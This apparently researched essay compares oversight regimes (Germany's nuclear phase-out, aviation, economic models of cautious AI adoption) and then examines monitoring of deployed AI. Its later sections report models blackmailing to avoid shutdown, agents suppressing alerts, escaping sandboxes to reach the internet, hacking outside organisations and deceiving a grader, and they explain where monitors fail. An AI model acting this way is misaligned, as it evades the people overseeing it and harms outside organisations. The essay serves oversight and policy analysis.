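In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Germans feared a similar accident at home, and some 250,000 people joined protests. Inspectors were already monitoring Germany's 17 reactors, and operators had to report faults. The government took eight reactors off the grid almost at once and decided within months to close them all by 2022, though neither the inspections nor the fault reports prompted these decisions. The last three reactors shut in April 2023.

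In the terms used earlier, Germany's response to Fukushima was alarmed rather than calibrated, because its reactors had not changed. Its reactor safety commission found in May 2011 that they were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. But fear after Fukushima was only part of the explanation. An earlier government had negotiated a phase-out on a similar timetable around 2000, and Angela Merkel's coalition had only recently extended the reactors' lives.

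Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each German power station would have produced between 2011 and 2017 if the reactors had stayed open. They found that the phase-out cut nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of those, imports about 10, gas about 8, and lignite, an especially dirty coal, most of the rest.

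The phase-out cost an estimated $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The underlying figures, from a table in Winters, *The Unintended Consequences*, are about 8,550 deaths a year from fossil-fuel power with the phase-out and 7,407 without it, a difference of just over 1,100.

That figure is uncertain. Jarvis and colleagues used a second method, based on pollution monitors near power stations, which put the value of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. They valued a life at $7.9 million, so the lower figure implies about 540 deaths a year. It is probably too low, because it counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, and fine particles travel much further. Their revised version, published in a journal in 2022, puts the total cost at €3 to €8 billion a year. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates 24,000 premature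 deaths in all, but it assumes that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost power until 2023, much more than the economists found.

Critics object more to the comparison than to the calculations. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, Berkeley researcher Mark Delucchi complained that everyone already knew coal was likely to be worse than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) point out that Germany reduced both coal and nuclear power while its carbon dioxide emissions fell. This shows that Germany could cut nuclear power and emissions at the same time, but not that emissions fell as fast as they could have. New wind and solar power more than replaced the lost nuclear output, but it could have replaced coal instead if the reactors had kept running.

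A more difficult objection is that Germany might have built less wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. After the decision, it raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 per cent. The economists tested this objection by assuming 30 terawatt-hours less renewable output in 2017 without the phase-out. One of them, Deschenes (2022), reports in *Out of phase* that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost power after they allowed for faster investment in renewables. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compared Germany with a weighted mix of European countries that kept their reactors. It didn't measure deaths, but it found that Germany's extra carbon dioxide from fossil fuels shrank from 2017 and had disappeared by 2023.

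The phase-out also removed the risk of an accident and reduced nuclear waste. According to Jarvis and colleagues, even the largest estimates of those benefits were far below $12 billion a year. Such estimates are averages, and people may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a rare disaster. But several hundred deaths a year is a serious harm, and Germany could have avoided many of them by closing coal plants first. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests this is partly because a nuclear accident is easy to picture, whereas nobody can say which power station caused a particular death from air pollution.

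### A ban that held

In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, a rare case of states prohibiting a weapon before any army had used it widely. The ban took effect in 1998. More than 100 states have joined, and no army is known to have deployed such weapons on a large scale since.

The ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, so it must have held for other reasons. Armies had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier, so they would have gained little by cheating. Even generals were repelled by the thought of thousands of blinded veterans, and nobody was making money from the weapon. States also gave up very little by obeying, because the ban was narrow. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and lasers in surgery and industry were unaffected.

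### When watching worked

Aviation is the clearest success among the five, and comparing it with the others suggests five conditions that made its success possible. The table's row for Germany covers pollution from the fuels that replaced nuclear power, because that is the harm that occurred.

| Case | Was the harm limited? | Was it visible? | Could people trace the cause? | Could they correct it? | Were reporters protected? |
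|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Yes, to one flight at a time | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Vioxx | For each patient, but not in total | No | Only through trials | Yes, by withdrawing the drug | Poorly |
| Recombinant DNA | Unknown at first | There was none to see | Laboratory tests were possible | Probably, while the work stayed indoors | Only by custom |
| Nuclear materials | No | Declared material was, secret work wasn't | Yes, from samples | Only if the state gave way | Inspectors were, insiders weren't |
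| German power | Yes, but it recurred every year | No | Only statistically | Yes, but slowly | Little depended on them |

The visibility of the danger made the most obvious difference. An airline can't overlook a crash, but Vioxx stayed on sale for more than four years after the first strong warning signs, whether one counts from when they began to appear in trials or when they reached the public, and nuclear inspectors in Iraq were looking in the wrong buildings. In both cases the remedy was to search for harm instead of waiting for reports, using controlled trials for drugs and samples from undeclared sites to detect uranium.

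Being able to trace a harm isn't enough to correct it. The FAA knew that the 737 MAX was dangerous, and the Security Council knew that North Korea had lied. Someone with the power to act must be willing to use it, and must do so in time. This is easier to arrange for a company that needs a licence than for a state with an army. Even then, action can come too late. Merck could stop selling Vioxx in a day, but that didn't help people who had already had heart attacks.

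The case for protecting people who report problems is strongest in aviation, where the person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who made the mistake. It is weaker elsewhere. Graham's treatment was a bad sign, but better protection for him might not have got Vioxx withdrawn sooner, because for most of that period there was no decisive trial. An Iraqi engineer who wrote to the inspectors would have been in danger even if they had promised confidentiality.

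Aviation could learn from crashes only because each one did limited harm. Where a single failure might be enormous, people didn't rely on learning from accidents. The biologists paused until they had precautions in place, then loosened them as test results came in. Nuclear inspectors watch the ingredients so that they can raise the alarm before there is a bomb. This kind of early warning requires something measurable that reliably comes before the disaster, such as the enriched uranium and plutonium that inspectors track.

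## When is it better to watch a technology in use than to hold it back?

People may not yet know whether a new technology will cause a disaster, or which signs would come before one. A government can hold the technology back until researchers know more, or it can let people use it and watch what happens. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, and their answers depend heavily on how people would learn more.

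### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody knows how valuable it would be if preserved. Development is irreversible, while preservation leaves the choice open until people know more. They showed that this gives preservation extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

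The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates the value of waiting for information with a forest that farmers could clear. If the forest holds very valuable genetic information, preserving it is worth 320. If not, preserving it is worth only 60, and waiting to find out and then clearing it is worth 140. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200. Someone who has to commit today will clear it, because preserving it is worth only 190 on average. Someone who can wait will keep the forest if the information is there and clear it otherwise, which is worth 230 on average. Economists call the difference of 30 between waiting and clearing at once the quasi-option value.

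In this example, waiting is also better than promising to preserve the forest forever, because the promise rules out clearing it even if it proves nearly worthless. For the same reason, a ban that governments will lift given good evidence of safety is usually better than a permanent one.

Waiting doesn't help if the missing knowledge can't be obtained, and it can itself cause irreversible damage. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where a government that delays action avoids spending money it can't get back, but the planet keeps warming. Similarly, if a medical use of AI is delayed, patients it would have saved could die.

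There are few estimates of how much waiting is worth in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the 158 respondents valued another year of learning at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the clean-up. The value of waiting therefore has to be estimated case by case.

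### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle turns a similar intuition into a rule for governments, but it has many versions. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) arranges them from weak to strong. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a weak version, says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, from a meeting of scientists, officials and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. The strongest versions forbid an activity until scientific evidence shows that it will do no damage.

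Sunstein considers the weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible but almost a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before acting. He rejects the strong versions because a principle against creating risks "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks too, so the principle forbids both the activity and the rule against it. Germany's nuclear phase-out is an example, since coal replaced much of the lost power. He thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than gains they never had, fear new dangers more than familiar ones, and think about how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is.

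This objection is strong against a universal principle but much weaker against a particular rule. Drug companies have to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. Some patients suffer while they wait for approval, but the rule does give clear direction, because legislators decided which risks the company must address. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs defends strong precaution against the charge of paralysis and notes that existing law already uses it. A legislature could likewise put the burden of proof on AI developers, provided it also considered what people would lose by waiting.

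Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This approach, which is close to calibrated monitoring, works well for dangers that produce more evidence as they grow, but less well for one that would produce hardly any until it was too late. In later work, he accepted that catastrophic risks may need a special form of precaution.

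### If people learn by waiting

Two economic models formalize the choice between watching a technology in use and holding it back, and they lead to very different recommendations. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. As long as no disaster happens, people grow more confident that none will.

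A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now is greater than the expected loss:

gain now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck

Here *μ* is the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, *λ* is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the economists' numerical example, *μ* starts at 20 per cent, *λ* is 5 per cent a year and *η* is 50 per cent, so the loss is initially weighted by their product, half a per cent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Sectors where a disaster would do less damage switch to the technology earlier.

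Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and that the damage in each sector would be between one and five times its output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the best path takes almost 60 years. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its possible damage also grows faster. More of its benefits also lie in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with the benefits, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

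The 40 and 60 years depend on inputs that Acemoglu and Lensman warn are enormously uncertain, so the figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. For the starting probability of 20 per cent, for instance, they took a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, about 10 per cent, and doubled it to include lesser disasters. The general result, that adoption should be gradual when some of it is irreversible and people learn more over time, is much more robust than the dates.

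Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early, because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in dangerous sectors before safer ones. For example, mass-produced disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company. A single tax on all uses can slow adoption but can't correct this order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, while letting other sectors use it.

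### If people learn by using

In the model just described, people learn at the same speed whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses it.

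Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 per period but has a one in four chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 60 in damage per period. Using it everywhere for one period loses 5 on average, so a government that looked only one period ahead would ban it. But full use also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it isn't, which happens three times in four, people gain another 10 in the second period, which adds 7.5 on average. Trying the technology is therefore worth 2.5 overall, which is better than banning it.

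This depends on being able to stop. If adoption is permanent, full use loses 10 on average over the two periods, and even a smaller trial isn't worthwhile. If the chance of harm is 18 per cent instead of 25, one period of use still loses money on average, but in Gans's model it is then worth adopting the technology permanently in a little under half the economy to learn whether the rest should follow.

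In his general results, he compares the best level of adoption in the first period with the level that would be best if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology without further information, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people learn | If they can undo adoption | If they can't undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
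| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

Whether people must watch a technology in use to learn about a harm depends on the harm. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a paper in Economic Policy, the costs of misinformation, disruption to education or the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use. Laboratory tests can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not what happens to schools when every pupil has one. Similarly, Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate until hospitals used it. But some harms can be discovered without releasing the technology. In a simulation, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its assignment.

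A more serious limit of Gans's argument is that it doesn't fit catastrophes well. In his model, people discover a harm by suffering it for one period. That can be a reasonable way to learn how chatbots affect homework, but not whether a system will cause a catastrophe, and after an existential catastrophe there may be no second period to apply the lesson in. Gans says the recent push for regulation is about harms with precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his conclusions apply much better to those.

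The economists' practical advice differs less than their models do. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption in a few sectors might teach people how to use a technology safely, and that faster adoption could be right if regulation prevented misuse. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of a pause. Both positions are compatible with starting on a small scale where mistakes do little harm.

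A regulator may not even know which kind of learning applies, and the companies that know more have reasons not to be frank about it. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best under the worst-case learning process. That policy can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research and development plus a hard limit on experimentation. The limit matters because it applies even when a company is sure that its next experiment is safe.

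### A worked example

The hypothetical numbers below illustrate the choice between a ban, a delay and monitored use. They are not estimates about AI.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, monitoring has a probability *d* of detecting the harm in time. If it does, people stop using the technology after one period and the loss is 20. If it doesn't, the loss is 1,000.

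If the technology is safe, people gain 20 in total. If it is harmful and monitoring catches it, they gain 10 and pay 20. The average value of monitored use is therefore:

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × [*d* × (10 − 20) − (1 − *d*) × 1,000] = 99*d* − 82

A permanent ban is worth 0, so monitored use is better only if *d* is above about 0.83. Here, even monitoring that caught four harms out of five would be slightly worse than a ban.

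Suppose a study could show in one period, without anyone using the technology, whether it is safe. Nine times in ten it would be, and people would gain 10 in the remaining period, so waiting is worth 9 on average. Monitored use is then better than waiting only if *d* is above about 0.92. If nothing can be learned without use, people who wait face the same gamble one period later with only one period of benefit left, so waiting loses them a benefit worth 9 on average.

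Real studies are rarely conclusive. If the study missed one harm in ten and people then used the technology without monitoring it, waiting would be worth −1, which is worse than a ban. If they also monitored it and caught nine in ten of the harms the study missed, waiting would be worth about 7.9, compared with 7.1 for the same monitoring without a study. In this case the best policy is to study the technology first and then monitor it in use.

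The calculation can also include Sunstein's objection. Giving a ban a value of 0 assumes that it does no harm. If it caused harm worth 20, for instance by keeping people using a more dangerous alternative, monitored use would be better whenever *d* was above about 0.63.

### What monitoring has to achieve

The case for monitoring depends on detecting harm in time. Monitoring that detects it only after 1,000 lives have been lost has failed, even if its reports are accurate.

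For monitoring to help, somebody also has to be able to stop the harm it detects. If nobody can, as may be the case with an AI model that people have downloaded, monitored use is worth −82 however good the monitoring is.

Finally, the case for allowing use is much stronger if it teaches people something they couldn't learn otherwise. If a study would give the same answer, the only advantage of starting now is that the benefits begin sooner, and monitoring has to be very reliable to make that worth the risk. Gans adds that the more a government invests in limiting damage, for example through better cybersecurity, the less it gains from speeding up adoption in order to learn.

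The reliability required of monitoring rises quickly with the size of the loss. One way to test monitoring is to plant harms and see whether it catches them. If it has caught all *n* planted harms so far, Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimated chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will miss the next one. The last column of the table shows how many planted harms in a row monitoring would have to catch before monitored use looked better than a ban.

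| Loss if monitoring misses the harm | *d* needed to beat a ban | *d* needed to beat a conclusive study | Planted harms caught in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | About 5,900 |

Four successful tests are easy to arrange, and 57 are possible. Nearly 6,000 would be a huge undertaking, and they would be informative only if the planted harms resembled the real one.

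### When the loss has no limit

If the possible loss is infinite, the expected loss from monitored use is also infinite for any *d* below 1, so an excellent monitor scores no better than a useless one. The probability of harm stops mattering too, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss counts as being as bad as a one-in-ten chance. This would favour a ban only if the ban itself carried no chance of an infinite loss. If the banned technology might have prevented extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic, both choices are infinitely bad and the calculation can't rank them.

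Infinite benefits can cause problems too. Acemoglu and Lensman have to assume that people discount the future faster than the new technology grows, because otherwise its benefits would add up to infinity. They also discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but might cause extinction. In that model, whether to use AI at all depends crucially on how much people dislike risk and on whether there is a limit to the wellbeing that extra consumption can bring.

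Treating extinction as a very large but finite loss makes the calculation possible again, but the answer depends on how large a loss we assume, and nobody knows how to choose that number. A government could instead set a maximum probability of such a loss and refuse any use that exceeds it. Aviation regulators similarly require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure with tests of individual parts and decades of flight records, but AI developers have no comparable way to show that a new system meets such a limit.

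## What does close monitoring of deployed AI consist of?

An AI company that can't prove a new model safe beforehand has to collect evidence as it goes. It tests the model, gives access to a few people and then to more, watches what they do with it, reports what goes wrong and lets outsiders check its work. If the findings are bad enough, it restricts or withdraws the model. It should also use what it learns to design the tests for the next model.

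### Tests before release

The company's own staff do most of the testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that after a worrying result, the company can make the model refuse certain requests from the public, fix it and test again, or postpone the release.

A frightening test result may not show much about how a model behaves in ordinary use. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. But the researchers had set out to produce blackmail, and if a model tried to email the chief executive instead, they added a line saying that he was on a plane. The experiment showed what a model might do when it had few other options,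 but not how often it would do so in an office. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions.

Reassuring test results can also mislead. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave outside that specific setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results become less reliable when testers move from a single model to several agents working together. Testing one agent alone would probably not have revealed the coordination between agents behind the attack on Hugging Face.

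A model can also do well on a test because its developer has trained it on the questions. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. There is still no agreed test result that obliges every company to postpone a release.

### Access in stages

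At each step from internal use to public release, the company sees how a larger and less predictable group uses the model, and can then decide whether to widen access. It can also limit the riskiest abilities to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

But a small trial is unlikely to reveal a rare harm. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, a trial of 10,000 sessions has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one. Staged access also ends permanently once a company publishes the model's weights.

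The first stage carries its own risks, since an agent inside the company can reach valuable systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) aimed to assess the danger from misaligned agents that AI companies use internally. In a voluntary pilot covering four weeks, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

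### Watching the model in use

A popular model has too many conversations for people to read, so a company can run an automatic monitor, often another AI model, that flags suspicious sessions for staff. The monitor checks users' requests and the model's answers. If the model is an agent, the monitor can also check the commands it runs and the reasoning it writes down. Staff then decide whether to ignore the flag, end the session, close the account or call the police.

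An agent may be able to interfere with its monitor. OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it uses internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the testers that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs when they published in October.

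Monitoring also requires the model to run where somebody can watch it. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer doesn't see their sessions.

### A thousand false alarms

Suppose people hold a million sessions with a model in one day, and ten are harmful. A monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. On average it raises 9.9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of the alarms are real. Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms here because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one.

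If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the company needs about 250 hours of work a day, or 32 people on eight-hour shifts. A service with a billion sessions a day would need about 32,000 people. Staff can also misjudge a real alarm. In June, a real alert led OpenAI staff to the ExploitGym test, but they advised that the test needn't stop. People who dismiss 99 false alarms for every real one are likely to make that mistake more often.

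The staff would also read the conversations of about 1,000 innocent people every day, including some about illnesses or marriages. The same people may be flagged repeatedly, because toxicologists and security researchers ask suspicious-looking questions as part of their jobs, so it is risky to treat several alarms about one person as independent evidence.

The company can raise the monitor's threshold so that it flags only the most suspicious sessions, or add a second automatic check to screen the monitor's alarms before they reach staff. The figures below are invented. With the higher threshold, the monitor catches 80 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of harmless ones. The second check passes on 95 per cent of true alarms and 2 per cent of false ones.

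| Set-up | Harmful sessions found, out of 10 | False alarms for staff | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 252 |
| Higher threshold | 8 | 100 | 7% | 27 |
| Original monitor and second check | 9.4 | 20 | 32% | 7 |

The higher threshold saves a lot of work but misses two harmful sessions a day instead of one every ten days. That may be acceptable for spam, but not for help with a biological weapon. The second check looks much better, but it works this well only if its mistakes differ from the monitor's. Two copies of the same model would probably miss the same tricks.

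The right threshold also depends on the response to an alarm. Blocking every flagged session would stop about ten harmful sessions and 1,000 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if a harmful session does more than about 100 times as much damage as a wrongful block. Help with making a deadly virus easily does that much damage, but most rude jokes don't. A 1 per cent chance of guilt is a poor reason to close someone's account or report them to the police, so a person should check the session first.

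Harm is easier to find where it is common. If 10,000 of the million sessions were harmful, the original monitor would raise 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so 91 per cent of its alarms would be true. A company's reviewers therefore find more harm when they focus on risky activities, such as agents taking hacking tests, than when they are spread evenly over all users.

### Reporting what went wrong

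After finding a harmful event, the company has to decide whom to tell. Other organisations need to know quickly if an agent has entered their systems, because they may have to change passwords and look for stolen data. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed such break-ins weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

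On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Telling them was useful, but judging by the number, much had probably gone unreported. AI companies still have no confidential system for reporting near misses like the one pilots use.

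### What binds and what is only promised

The table covers the main rules for monitoring and reporting. The first four are law, though two don't apply yet, and the last is a promise.

| Rule | When it applies | What companies must do | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Test models, reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay | The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, request its restriction or withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
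| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses such as hiring | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | Monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | National authorities can act |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
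| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Monitor abilities and behaviour, and work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Nothing, legally |

The dates for high-risk uses come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 applies to employers rather than developers, requiring them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

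These laws fit the events of July badly. The EU's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they probably did not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. California's law does cover models used inside the company, since the largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from that use. But its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents in July were trying to deceive an automated grader during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition covers what they did.

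California has so far relied on older law. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that it has been open about its efforts to fix it. The court hasn't ruled yet. If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but that would come long after the harm.

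The White House accord is broader than any of these laws in that it promises outside auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. In a conversation with Shapira, the journalist Robert Wright summed it up as the companies saying they will police themselves. Some members of Congress want to go further and require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

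### Outsiders inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They can see how the company trained a model, what its monitors flagged and what worried staff, as well as the finished model that an ordinary tester sees.

Outside reviewers had already disagreed with a company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. The reviewers thought a staff survey in the report was little evidence of the overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

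Anthropic announced in October that METR, an outside evaluator, had begun working inside the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, sets out their terms.

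| Company and assessor | What the assessor examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Lasts four months, and staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent support before publication |
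| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, with no publication of results on internal models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the closest to what the companies promised. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. OpenAI's arrangements are much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem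 able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

Zvi is glad that the assessments are happening, but points out that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is the most important gap, because July's worst mistakes were decisions by staff who had already seen the warnings, and an assessor who studies only the model would miss those decisions.

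Employees could fill some of these gaps, but they may lose their jobs for talking to outsiders. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Zvi reports that the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage others from speaking to assessors. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their managers, but it doesn't cover reports to assessors.

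Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Many company auditors are also paid by the firms they audit, but the law specifies what they must examine and penalises them if they lie.

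Investigators also have little time. Ryan Greenblatt, one of those who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, later wrote on X that the AI agents they relied on often left out key details or got them wrong, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the complaint is Greenblatt's own.

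### Triggers and the pauses of 2026

California's law comes close to creating triggers with responses settled in advance. A large developer must publish the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, describe what it will do if a model reaches them, and follow that framework. But the developer chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons.

Companies did change course because of evidence in 2026, several times:

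- In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it also moved resources to safety. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations after finding that its models had broken into real organisations, and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
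- In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.
- Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

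The September pause lasted 11 days. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* explains that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network and improved its ability to shut agents down. It resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't mean that no route exists.

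The August pause was late. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission on 26 May, but it announced the pause twelve weeks later, after its agents had attacked another company. If unauthorised internet access had triggered a pause, training would have stopped in May, and the July attack might not have happened. Such a trigger would sometimes stop harmless runs, but a few days' delay does far less harm than a break-in at another company.

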